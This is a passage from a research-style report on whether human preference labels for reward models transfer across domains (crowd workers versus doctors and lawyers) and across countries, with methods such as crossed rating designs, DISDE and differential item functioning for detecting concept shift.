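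These pairs were easier than those a law firm would meet, because Huang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in rubric score and dropped any where a human check disagreed with the automatic preference. The preferred answers were also a third longer on average, so a reward model could gain some accuracy just by favouring longer answers. The labels follow rubrics based on reference answers, so the test measures how well general reward models recognise a correct and complete legal answer, not how well they predict lawyers' choices.

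*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses AI judges for a dataset with almost the same name as Huang and colleagues'. Rebuilding the preferences from other AI judges' annotations left the preferred answer unchanged in 92% of pairs, but this doesn't show that lawyers would prefer the same answers.

In *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three general practitioners compared answers to 1,026 questions about medical images. Open models with up to 13 billion parameters matched the doctors' choices between 51% and 65% of the time. The researchers had picked questions that small models found difficult, so some of these models may have failed to understand the images rather than the doctors' preferences. In a check of 84 uncertain cases, at least two of the three doctors always agreed, which is inevitable when three people choose between two answers.

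Crowd workers' preference for clarity is the one most likely to hold for doctors too, at least in part. Both groups can tell when an answer is badly organised or contradicts itself, and in Afolabi and colleagues' study, lay trust rose with physicians' ratings of logical consistency for two of the three models. A preference for simplicity is less likely to hold, since doctors may find it a waste of time to read an explanation of every term.

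A lay rater can see that an answer about migraines does not help with a question about seizures, but would find it much harder to tell which facts about a patient matter. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees to mark the relevant sentences in exam-style descriptions of patients. The best of four language models matched their labels only 66% of the time. Models often focused on an extreme lab value that was irrelevant to the question, and a lay rater might easily do the same.

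A reward model cannot learn to recognise medical errors from the labels of crowd workers who cannot see those errors. It also cannot learn from those labels how much detail a doctor wants in a medical record, or how much caution a lawyer wants in a letter to a client. To train a model on these judgements, a developer needs labels from doctors and lawyers, or at least a reliable reference to check the facts against.

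A reward model that learned only the transferable qualities could also make a chatbot worse. Among the ChatGPT answers that Afolabi and colleagues tested, those that lay people found easiest to understand tended to be the ones physicians rated as less accurate. If that pattern holds more widely, a hospital that used such a model for best-of-n selection would tend to show its doctors more readable but less accurate answers, and the reward model's scores would not reflect the drop in accuracy.

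## Do people in different countries judge the same answers differently?

Doctors and lay people often disagree because doctors know more medicine. People in two countries can disagree even when neither group knows more, for instance about whether a chatbot should mention faith when comforting the bereaved. A developer with labels from the United States who wants to offer a chatbot in India needs to know how common such disagreements are.

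The largest study of this question is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mostly at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region. Every participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a pool of 60, and chose their favourite of four answers to each. The prompts were everyday requests, such as what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and half the Indian participants read them in English.

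The language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four answers. One was its default. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for answers reflecting different values, then picked one from each end of a scale and one from the middle. The scale was usually one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

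In this crossed design, raters from every domain judge the same items, so a different mix of questions cannot explain a difference in their choices, as it could in most of the comparisons between doctors and lay people.

### The spread within countries and the gaps between them

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 for the traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for the middle answer and 1 for the opposite end, then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but many had scores towards the ends of both scales. The five distributions looked much alike. The researchers conclude that the two scales do not explain differences between countries on these prompts, although they do on the World Values Survey. They suggest this is because the survey asks about subjects like God, abortion and national pride, while their prompts were everyday and non-political.

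However, their main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The default answers leaned strongly towards self-expression, so leaving them out could hide a difference in values. Suppose that in both the United States and India, the other choices split evenly between the two ends of the self-expression scale. The main analysis would then show no difference between the two countries. But if we count the default as a self-expression answer, 80.5% of American choices (61% + 19.5%) would favour self-expression, compared with 67.5% of Indian ones (35% + 32.5%).

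Careless choosing probably does not explain the gap. Someone who picks at random from four answers picks the default 25% of the time, so about 72% of Indian choices would have to be random to bring the American rate of 61% down to 35%. Americans may be more used to the way chatbots write, which would make the default attractive to them for reasons that have little to do with values.

Some of the spread within each country would probably disappear if each person made more choices, though people within a country surely do want different things. Each participant saw about seven prompts for each scale, and without the default choices, the average American's score on a scale rests on fewer than three answers. Even if everyone had chosen at random among the three non-default answers, the scores would have centred on the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25.

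### How much nationality accounts for

Nationality accounts for an estimated 3% of the variation in whether somebody chose the default. Zhang and colleagues do not give this figure, but one can calculate it from the default rates. Across the five countries, people chose the default 49% of the time, so the variance of a single choice is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. The five national rates have a variance of 0.0075 around their average, which is 3% of 0.25.

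For someone who does not know a participant's country, the best guess is always "not the default", which would be right 51% of the time. Knowing the country would raise that to 57%.

The other 97% includes people's inconsistency, which no trait could predict. In the small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. For an evenly balanced choice, this would mean only about 36% of the variation is stable, and nationality would account for about 8% of the stable part. The 3% could also be too low because it counts only differences in the overall rate. If Indians liked the default more than Americans did on some prompts and less on others, those differences would partly cancel out.

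A trait that predicts individual choices poorly can still matter to a developer, because a reward model learns the group's choice probabilities. The American and Indian rates differ by 26 points on the same pool of items. Unless the translations changed how good the answers were, the choice probabilities must differ on at least some prompts, which is a concept shift.

### Differences that ordinary answers cannot reveal

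Most preference datasets would show less of this shift, because their answers hardly differ in the values they express. Developers usually have one or more models write several answers to a prompt independently. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer their prompts in English, nearly all the models mainly gave answers that expressed secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the range that the models covered. On average, a set of four answers from the same model included one expressing traditional values 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time.

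The researchers give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer in the dataset is secular, raters from a religious country and a secular country might make the same choices. A developer who compared their labels would find no concept shift, because no rater had to choose between a religious answer and a secular one.

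Suppose that 70% of people in one country and 30% in another choose a traditional answer whenever a set of answers includes one. If 15% of sets include one, people choose it 10.5% of the time in the first country and 4.5% in the second, a gap of six points. If 60% of sets include one, the rates are 42% and 18%, a gap of 24 points.

Zhang and colleagues reached that 60% by asking a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". This also raised the share of sets with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

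They then tested whether the change helps a model learn values from preference data. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries talked to chatbots, and had GPT-4o choose the most traditional answer in each set of answers. After DPO training on these choices, a small Llama model gave a more traditional answer than its original version 49% of the time when one model had written the answers independently, 56% when 21 models had written them, and 81% when one model had written four diverse answers together. GPT-4o both labeled the data and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from each kind of dataset, but not what people in any country want.

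A hidden difference does no harm as long as the reward model scores only secular answers, because the two countries agree about those. But a developer might conclude from that agreement that one reward model suits both countries. Religious users would then keep getting secular answers, however well the reward model ranked those answers. The difference could also appear when the chatbot changes language. Some of the 21 models gave more traditional and survival answers in Hindi than in English, so a reward model trained on English answers would have to make comparisons that were rare in its training data.

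### What people prefer and what they think others expect

Someone asked to choose the better answer might report a personal preference or what their society considers proper. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked about each separately in *Whose Norms?*. They recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each read seven scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with what a character would rather do. For example, a diner in an American restaurant can tip 15–20% or round up the bill. Participants said what they would do in the character's place, and what most people in that situation would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the character's preference over the custom.

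| Participants' country | What they would do | What others would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

Brazilians were the most willing to ignore a custom themselves, but South Africans were the most likely to think others would accept it. The instructions to raters could therefore create or hide a difference between countries. If a developer asked Brazilians which answer suits the culture and South Africans which answer they like, the two groups would seem to differ by only about 4 points. Swapping the questions would reduce the apparent difference to about 1 point.

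The gaps are larger when both groups are asked the same question, and their direction depends on the question. Brazilians chose the personal preference 8 points more often than South Africans when asked what they would do, but 11 points less often when asked what others would consider appropriate.

These figures are rough. The second question concerned the country where the scenario took place, which was often not the participant's own. The instructions told participants which option followed the local custom, so their answers partly show how binding they thought a stated custom was. Borah and colleagues also report 4,098 valid judgments, although 200 people answering two questions about each of seven scenarios would give only 2,800.

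Borah and colleagues also measured how much worse a statistical model fitted the choices when they removed each factor. For personal choices, removing the scenario's country raised the misfit by 67 units and removing the participant's country raised it by 18, while removing age and gender made no difference. Both countries had a significant effect, but the scenario's country is part of the input, so only the effect of the participant's country shows that people from different countries judged somewhat differently. The comparison exaggerates the importance of the scenario's country because the scenarios came from more countries than the participants did, and a factor with more categories can fit more of the variation by chance.

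Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiar customs seem more negotiable. Outsiders who have read one line about a custom may all defer to it because they know little else about it. A developer who hired outsiders to judge answers about India might therefore get more consistent labels than Indians would give, but those labels could predict Indians' choices less well.

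### Local raters and local facts

*CARE* contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with native speakers' ratings of about 31,700 answers. When other native speakers rated a sample of the same answers, their ratings correlated with the originals at 0.89 to 0.93. The agreement is very close, but the original raters were also judging factual accuracy, and people who agree on the facts can still want different things from an answer.

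Native speakers did not always know those facts themselves. Without looking anything up, they could answer 87% to 100% of the questions about social norms. Of the questions about language, proverbs and slang, Chinese speakers could answer 56%, Japanese speakers 23% and Arabic speakers 20%. A chatbot that does well on such questions has information that many local people lack, but it may not share their preferences.

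Training on these ratings raised the average score of Gemma2-9B, a small language model, from 6.5 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale for Chinese questions, from 5.3 to 5.8 for Arab ones and from 5.1 to 5.3 for Japanese ones. Training on translated general preferences slightly lowered its Chinese score. Models improved little where they had little relevant knowledge to begin with, which suggests that the ratings mostly improved their use of existing knowledge. *CARE* does not compare two cultures' ratings of the same answer, so it cannot show whether Chinese and Japanese readers would disagree.

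*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* has a similar limitation. In its benchmark, reward models pick the best of four answers to each of 8,576 prompts. The top model was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and questions about values were the hardest. The researchers created each correct answer by giving a strong model a reference text about the culture, and the wrong answers by giving models mismatched texts. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can match an answer to a description of a culture. If 60% of people in a country preferred one answer and 40% another, a benchmark with one correct answer would count the minority's choice as wrong.

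*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) turned seven reward models' scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the percentages of people who gave each answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for PRISM's participants as a whole. The match varied more between models than between demographic groups. Some of the variation between models may reflect only how spread out each model's scores are, since doubling every score changes the percentages but not the ranking. On US opinion surveys, the models tended to match the same groups best, which suggests that they share some leanings.

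### Separating language from culture

Tests that reuse old labels for translated prompts change the language but not the culture. Studies that recruit new raters in each country usually change both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, for example, French and American participants differed in both language and culture.

The Indian participants who read English saw the same text as the Americans, so comparing these two groups would avoid differences caused by translation. But the published default rate for India combines the English readers with the Hindi readers. Participants also chose their language, so the English readers probably differed from other Indians in education and income. Borah and colleagues wrote their scenarios in English, so translation can't explain their results, but their study leaves out people who do not read English.

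Reward models can also react to language when people would not. The cultural benchmark paper tested reward models on edited answers about Arab, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. The edits changed the cultural content, removed the culture's name, translated the answer or reworded it. The best models' scores changed most when the content changed, but weaker models reacted more to the other edits. A weak model might therefore score an answer differently in Hindi even if Indians and Americans judged it identically. A developer could mistake this error for a cultural difference, although it comes from a covariate shift.

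### Predicting one person's choice

A fuller list of traits might predict a person's judgments better than nationality alone. PRISM records its participants' age, gender, education, religion and region, among other things. But each participant wrote their own prompts and was the only person to judge the answers, so two groups' choices could differ because they asked different questions. In DICES, another dataset, several people rated each conversation, but they judged safety rather than general preference.

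Research on other kinds of labelling gives mixed results. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, location, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which giving a model each rater's group helped no more than giving it randomly assigned groups. Yet in the paper's own results, combining several traits helped substantially. This may be because a long enough list of traits identifies a single rater. The model could then learn that person's habits, which would not help it predict the choices of new people in another country.

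*P1SCO* (2026) reports that nationality, age, gender, politics and personality all significantly predicted how people labelled social media conversations. But its dataset has more than 28,000 labels, so even small differences could be statistically significant. If the labels were independent and two groups each supplied half, a gap of about 1.2 percentage points between the groups would be enough.

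Inconsistent scoring limits how well anyone can predict a person's scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave an identical answer to an identical prompt scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. These cases come from a search only for inconsistent scores, so they do not show how common such scores are.

Developers also cannot reliably replace missing raters by telling an AI judge to answer as a 40-year-old Indian woman would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), such instructions moved the judges' answers closer to those of groups the judges already favoured and further from those of other groups. Borah and colleagues found that giving models a participant's country, age and gender did not consistently bring the models' answers closer to people's.

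### Different standards, or different people and facts?

People in different countries might judge answers differently because they hold different standards. Or people of the same kind might judge alike everywhere, while countries differ in their mix of people and in local facts such as tipping customs. Local facts are easier to deal with, since a developer can add the country to the prompt. Local facts probably explain little of the gap in default rates, because Zhang and colleagues chose everyday prompts and did not translate the few that made no sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test.

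The mix of people could matter more. For a separate dataset, Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Of these raters, 74% of the Indians but only 42% of the Americans were under 35. The researchers also provide subsets that match each country's own mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, but the mix still differs between countries, with 67% of the Indians and 40% of the Americans under 35.

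A single trait would need a very large effect to explain the whole gap in default rates. If the survey samples differed in age as much as these subsets do, older people would have to choose the default about 98 percentage points more often than younger people for age alone to produce a 26-point gap. Several traits together might explain the gap, as could one that differs more between the countries, such as religion.

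With religion, the two explanations begin to overlap, because saying that India has more religious people is partly a way of saying that Indians hold different standards. The distinction is still useful in practice. If religious Americans choose the same answers as religious Indians, the developer can give more weight to the labels it already has from religious Americans, but otherwise it needs labels from India.

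## How to find out which kind of change a target domain involves

The hospital can test whether its questions differ from the crowd workers' without asking anyone to judge an answer. It can mix 1,000 of its logged inputs with 1,000 source inputs, train a classifier on half of the mixture to predict which domain each input came from, and test the classifier on the other half. If the two domains had the same mix of inputs, the classifier would be right about half the time, and on 1,000 test inputs it would rarely exceed 53% accuracy by chance. In the running example, where medical pairs make up 10% of the source and 80% of the target, the best possible classifier is right 85% of the time.

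This is a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. *Explanation Shift* (2023) describes work by Rabanser and colleagues that compressed inputs into fewer dimensions before running such tests. It also warns that watching a model's inputs and predictions is not enough to detect every change. The classifier isn't given the choices, so it would be right 85% of the time whether doctors choose the longer answer on 80% of medical pairs or on 40%. An accuracy of 50% wouldn't rule out a change in preferences either, because doctors could ask the same questions as the crowd workers and prefer the opposite answers.

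The test's most useful output is the list of inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target domain, because few source inputs resemble them. Someone should read a sample of these to see whether the source lacks a topic, such as drug interactions, or whether the inputs differ only in formatting, such as bullet points, which may matter very little.

Two other signals require no labels, but neither reliably shows whether preferences differ. A reward model's confidence does not respond to changed preferences. A language model can draw on what doctors have written, so the hospital could ask one to judge each pair twice, once as a doctor and once as a crowd worker. But a gap between its answers might reflect a stereotype, and the absence of a gap might mean only that the instruction had little effect. The hospital would do better to use the predicted gaps to choose which pairs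 to show to people. It should also pick some pairs at random, because otherwise it will miss differences that the language model did not predict.

### The crossed design

To measure a change in judgments, the hospital needs a crossed study like the five-country survey. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population the gold standard for preference data. A study of this kind could run as follows:

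1. Draw 100 everyday pairs at random from the source and 100 medical pairs at random from the hospital's logs, with answers from the models that each domain really uses.
2. Recruit 40 crowd workers and 40 doctors. Give everyone the same instructions, the same interface and the same question, such as "Which answer is better for the person who asked?"
3. Give each rater ten everyday and ten medical pairs, chosen at random, so that four people from each group judge every pair. Shuffle the order of the answers.
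4. A few days later, show each rater two of their own pairs again, with the answers swapped.
5. Keep every individual choice, and compare disagreement between the groups with disagreement inside each group.

Random assignment prevents the confounding that arises when people write their own prompts. The everyday pairs act as a control. If doctors differ from crowd workers as much on questions about birthday presents as on medical questions, the difference has little to do with medicine.

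The comparison in the last step has a convenient form. Suppose a share p of crowd workers and a share q of doctors would choose the first answer of a pair. Two crowd workers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two doctors with probability 2q(1 − q), and a crowd worker and a doctor with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two within-group rates from the between-group rate leaves exactly

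(p − q)²

The table applies this to the running example, assuming that every pair of a given type has the same choice probability.

| Pairs | Two crowd workers disagree | Two doctors disagree | Crowd worker and doctor disagree | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 42% | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| Medical, same judgments | 32% | 32% | 32% | 0 points |
| Medical, changed judgments | 32% | 48% | 56% | 16 points |

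An excess of 16 percentage points (0.16) means a gap of 40 points in the choice probability, since 0.4² is 0.16. The average excess over many pairs is the average squared gap.

The excess can reveal differences that cancel out in the overall rates. Suppose crowd workers choose the longer answer 90% of the time on half of the medical pairs and 50% on the other half, and doctors do the reverse. Both groups then choose the longer answer 70% of the time overall, but the excess is still 16 points. However, it is not very sensitive to small gaps. If 80% of crowd workers and 70% of doctors choose the longer answer on every pair, the excess is only one point. A simple comparison of the two rates would detect that difference with much less data, so the hospital should calculate both.

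To see whether an excess could be due to chance, the hospital can shuffle the labels "doctor" and "crowd worker" among the raters, keeping each rater's choices together, and recalculate the excess after each of a few thousand shuffles. If the real excess is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The repeated pairs help separate carelessness from a real change. Tired doctors who often choose at random would contradict themselves more than the crowd workers do, and their rates would move towards 50% on everyday pairs as well as medical ones. If the doctors repeat their choices as reliably as the crowd workers and still prefer the other answer, noise is a poor explanation for the difference.

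### When crowd workers cannot judge the target's pairs

When crowd workers compare answers about drug interactions, their choices may reveal nothing about what they value. High agreement among them would not rule this out, because they could all fall for the same fluent mistake. A better check is to plant an error. For example, a hospital could take an answer that a doctor has verified, change a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg, and show workers both versions. If they choose the correct version only about half the time, they cannot detect the error.

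The next step depends on the purpose of the study. If the hospital wants to know whether it can train a reward model on medical labels from crowd workers, the workers' uninformed choices are the right thing to measure, because the model would learn from those choices.

To find out whether crowd workers and doctors share standards, the hospital first has to remove the difference in knowledge. It can attach a short factual note to each pair, or it can use pairs in which doctors have confirmed that both answers are correct, leaving only length, order or tone to judge. If the two groups agree on those pairs, the hospital can have crowd workers label style and doctors label accuracy.

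Raters could also say whether they felt able to judge a pair. They should answer this after choosing a response, because letting them pick "can't tell" instead would remove the hardest pairs from one group's data more often than from the other's and make the agreement rates impossible to compare.

Doctors, however, can judge everyday questions well, so that half of the crossed design always works. If they disagree with crowd workers even on those questions, the hospital has an early warning of concept shift. Agreement on everyday pairs is weaker evidence against it, because a doctor may want the same things as anyone else from a recipe but something different from a treatment plan.

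### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose a share p of one group and a share q of the other choose the longer answer. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation for the number of independent comparisons needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. To tell 80% from 40%, the hospital needs 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.16, or about 20 comparisons per group. To tell 80% from 70%, it needs 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. The approximation gives slightly too few comparisons when samples are as small as 20, so a careful researcher would collect a few more.

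Testing whether a majority preference has disappeared takes fewer comparisons than detecting a smaller drop, and is usually more important. Distinguishing 80% from an even split takes about 36 comparisons per group. If the share preferring one answer drops from 80% to 70%, the majority still prefers it, and best-of-n selection would still pick the same answer, provided that the drop is similar on every pair.

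These numbers assume that every comparison involves a new pair and a new rater. In practice each rater judges many pairs and several raters judge each pair, so the choices overlap in what they can show. Ten choices by a doctor who dislikes long answers are partly ten measurements of one doctor. The required number grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) · ρ_rater + (k − 1) · ρ_pair

Here m is the number of pairs each rater judges, k is the number of raters from the same group who judge each pair, and the two ρ's are the correlations between choices made by the same rater and between choices about the same pair. When both groups judge the same pairs, differences between pairs that affect both groups equally cancel out, so ρ_pair only needs to reflect how much the gap between the groups varies from pair to pair.

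In the study above, each rater judges ten medical pairs, and four people from each group judge each pair. If both correlations are 0.1, the factor is 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.2, which raises the 20 comparisons to 44 and the 290 to about 640. The study collects 400 medical choices from each group, equivalent to about 180 independent ones. That is more than enough to find a reversal, and enough to detect a gap of about 13 points if crowd workers are at 80%.

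Showing the same ten pairs to hundreds of doctors would reveal a lot about those pairs but little about other medical questions. Similarly, having a handful of doctors each judge hundreds of pairs would reveal little about how other doctors judge.

Testing topics separately requires more comparisons. If the hospital tests ten topics at the 5% level and the groups agree on all of them, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each topic at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the 20 comparisons per topic to about 33 and the 290 to about 490, before any allowance for repeated raters and pairs.

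Two groups may disagree even if a test finds no difference between them. If 80% of both groups choose the longer answer, with 20 comparisons per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −25 to +25 points. With 290 comparisons per group, it is about ±6.5 points. The hospital should decide in advance how large a gap it could tolerate, and conclude that judgments match only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

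All of this costs little compared with a full dataset. The 40 doctors would make 880 choices, including repeats. That would take about 26 hours and cost $630 at the pace and pay of the physicians who relabelled medical comparisons for *ClinAlign*, or about $10,500 at the $400 an hour that recruiters offered attorneys.

### What existing data can show

If a hospital already has some doctors' labels, they can help show which kind of change is involved, even if no crowd worker judged the same pairs. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), divides a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed judgments. It needs enough target labels to evaluate a model, though not enough to train one.

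DISDE compares judgments only on inputs that are reasonably common in both domains. It defines a shared mix of inputs in which the frequency of each input x is proportional to

P_S(x) · P_T(x) / ( P_S(x) + P_T(x) )

The shared mix gives large weight only to inputs that both domains contain. To approximate it, the developer trains the same kind of domain classifier as in the two-sample test, then gives more weight to examples that, according to the classifier, could have come from the other domain. The method then changes one thing at a time.

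In the running example, the shared mix is about 65% everyday pairs and 35% medical pairs. The table shows how the source-trained reward model's performance changes from the source to a target where doctors choose the longer answer on only 40% of medical pairs.

| Mix of inputs | Whose choices | Model matches rater |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Crowd workers | 71.0% |
| Shared | Crowd workers | 73.5% |
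| Shared | Doctors | 59.4% |
| Target | Doctors | 46.0% |

DISDE attributes the 14-point drop in the middle step to changed judgments. It attributes the 13-point drop in the last step to inputs, since the target has more medical pairs than the shared mix does. But if doctors judged as crowd workers do, the model would match 78% of target choices, which is better than in the source, so the changed judgments are responsible for the whole decline. DISDE counts some of it under inputs because the last step already uses the doctors' choices. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that DISDE measures the two input terms under different judgments, and that the division between them can be somewhat arbitrary. A developer who mistook the 13-point drop for an ordinary covariate shift might buy more medical labels from crowd workers, which would not help.

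The middle term is still informative, because it would be zero if doctors and crowd workers agreed. But it can also be zero when they disagree, because it depends on one model's accuracy, and changes that make the model right on some pairs can offset those that make it wrong on others.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They constructed each shift themselves, so they could check the diagnosis:

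- A model trained in West Virginia without information on education was 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. DISDE blamed inputs that were rare or missing in training, and a model trained on more people of all ages reached 73%.
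- When the training data contained all ages but too many young people, DISDE blamed the mix of inputs. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

They also used DISDE to examine why a feature-alignment method did no better than ordinary training at classifying land use from satellite images. Alignment reduced the loss due to differences in the features but increased the loss due to changes in the relation between features and labels. Zhao and colleagues' theorem would predict this trade-off.

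When the data is text, the developer has to give the classifier a compressed representation of each pair, and whatever the representation leaves out becomes hidden context. If the representation omits doses, for instance, and the hospital's longer answers more often contain dangerous doses, doctors will seem to have turned against long answers. Rerunning the analysis with a richer representation is a sensible way to check for this.

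DISDE is of little use if the two domains barely overlap. Chen and Xia designed their algorithm, DataShifts, for that situation. It estimates their measure of concept shift, which compares the labels of matched source and target inputs, but it counts ordinary disagreement as concept shift. If 70% of crowd workers and 70% of doctors choose the first answer on every pair, the two groups have the same preferences. But a random crowd worker's choice differs from a random doctor's 42% of the time, so DataShifts would report a concept shift of 0.42 instead of zero.

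Chen and Xia prove that label noise can only raise the estimate, and they bound the increase. For choices split 70 to 30, the bound is about 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1. In their simulation, with numerical labels and a true shift of 1.0, the estimate was 0.14 too high when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.45 too high when it was 2. They expect the problem to be small where inputs largely determine labels. Inputs determine labels less in preference data, where raters in the same group often disagree more than a quarter of the time.

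A developer could correct for this by splitting the crowd workers' data in half at random, measuring the "shift" between the halves, doing the same for the doctors, and subtracting the average of these two values from the shift between the groups. Chen and Xia use a similar subtraction when they estimate covariate shift, because even two samples from the same distribution differ. For preference labels on well-matched pairs, the result would be the same (p − q)² as in the crossed design. If the matched inputs are far apart, part of the result would still reflect differences between the questions.

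### How common each change is in other data

Before collecting anything, the hospital might ask which kind of change is more likely. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies DISDE to records about income, health insurance, house moves, traffic accidents and taxi rides. It examines 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy. In 87% of these pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction), most of the loss came from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion from 7,650 pairs in three datasets of this type, and contrasts this with image data, where changes in the inputs dominate.

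Liu and colleagues think such changes are less likely in language, because a text usually contains most of what one needs to predict its label. That is reasonable when the label is an article's topic, but much less convincing for preferences, which also depend on who is choosing and what they know. Most datasets leave out both, so a comparison resembles a census record with missing columns. These percentages are not a forecast for the hospital, because they describe other kinds of data and the 87% covers only cases where accuracy had already fallen sharply.

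Liu and colleagues' case study shows how a developer can look for the cause of a drop in accuracy. A model trained on California census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in Puerto Rico. The researchers fitted one model to each place, gave extra weight to the kinds of people found in both, and used a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. The largest disagreement was over university-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

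These jobs require a lot of communication, so the researchers guessed that language mattered and added each person's English proficiency to the data. The loss shrank to 2.1 points. Adding it did not significantly improve the results in South Dakota, so a missing variable that matters in one target domain may not matter in another.

They also found that adding 250 labelled people from the group with the largest disagreement improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 at random. But they identified that group using 4,000 labelled people from Puerto Rico. A hospital with only 100 doctors' labels could easily pick the wrong topic for further labelling.

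Accuracy on the California source data was a poor basis for choosing a model for Puerto Rico. Across many versions of 22 methods, it explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. When the researchers created a shift in age within California, source accuracy explained 84%. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the paper, also reports that methods designed to be robust performed no better than ordinary ones. By analogy, the reward model that scores best on crowd workers' choices may not be best for doctors if the two groups judge differently.

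### Lessons from psychometrics

Exam designers have long had to decide whether two groups differ in ability or whether a particular question works differently for them. A question shows differential item functioning if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a maths problem about cricket may be harder for Americans than for equally able Indians. To detect this, testers match people on their scores for the rest of the exam and compare how the matched groups do on the question.

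The hospital could use the same idea to find out whether doctors generally prefer shorter answers or differ from crowd workers only on certain topics. It would measure how often each rater chooses the longer answer across a set of reference pairs, match doctors with crowd workers who have the same rate, and compare their choices on each topic. If matched raters agree on every topic, one adjustment for length might be enough. If they differ only on drug interactions, the hospital needs labels on that topic.

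Somebody has to choose the reference pairs, and the same data give different results depending on that choice. In the running example, the groups agree on everyday pairs, but doctors choose the longer answer 40 points less often on medical pairs. If everyday pairs are the reference, medical pairs look like the exception. Using medical pairs instead makes doctors seem to have a general dislike of long answers that disappears on everyday questions. With an equal mixture of both, doctors would seem to choose the longer answer 20 points too often on everyday pairs and 20 points too rarely on medical pairs.

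Testers often start with all the questions, remove those that look unusual, recalculate everyone's score from the rest, and repeat. This works well if most questions function the same way for both groups, but testers cannot establish this from the scores, so they must already know some questions that mean the same to everyone before they can find the others.

The crossed design detects concept shift without reference pairs, so the hospital can answer its main question without circular reasoning. The hospital needs reference pairs only to separate that shift into a general taste and an effect of the topic.

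Surveys face a related problem because respondents can use the same rating scale differently. One remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves. In a 2004 study, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents rated themselves higher, but they also rated the imaginary people higher. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with the ratings they gave the vignettes, Mexican respondents ranked higher.

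Developers who use graded preferences could include anchor pairs in the same way. If doctors call one answer in an anchor pair "slightly better" and crowd workers call it "much better", the developer could correct for the doctors' more cautious use of the scale. This correction assumes that respondents use the scale for anchors as they do for other pairs, and that an anchor means the same thing to both groups. The second assumption brings the circularity back. A developer might create an anchor by deleting a paragraph from a good answer, expecting everybody to find it worse, but a hurried doctor could prefer the shorter version.

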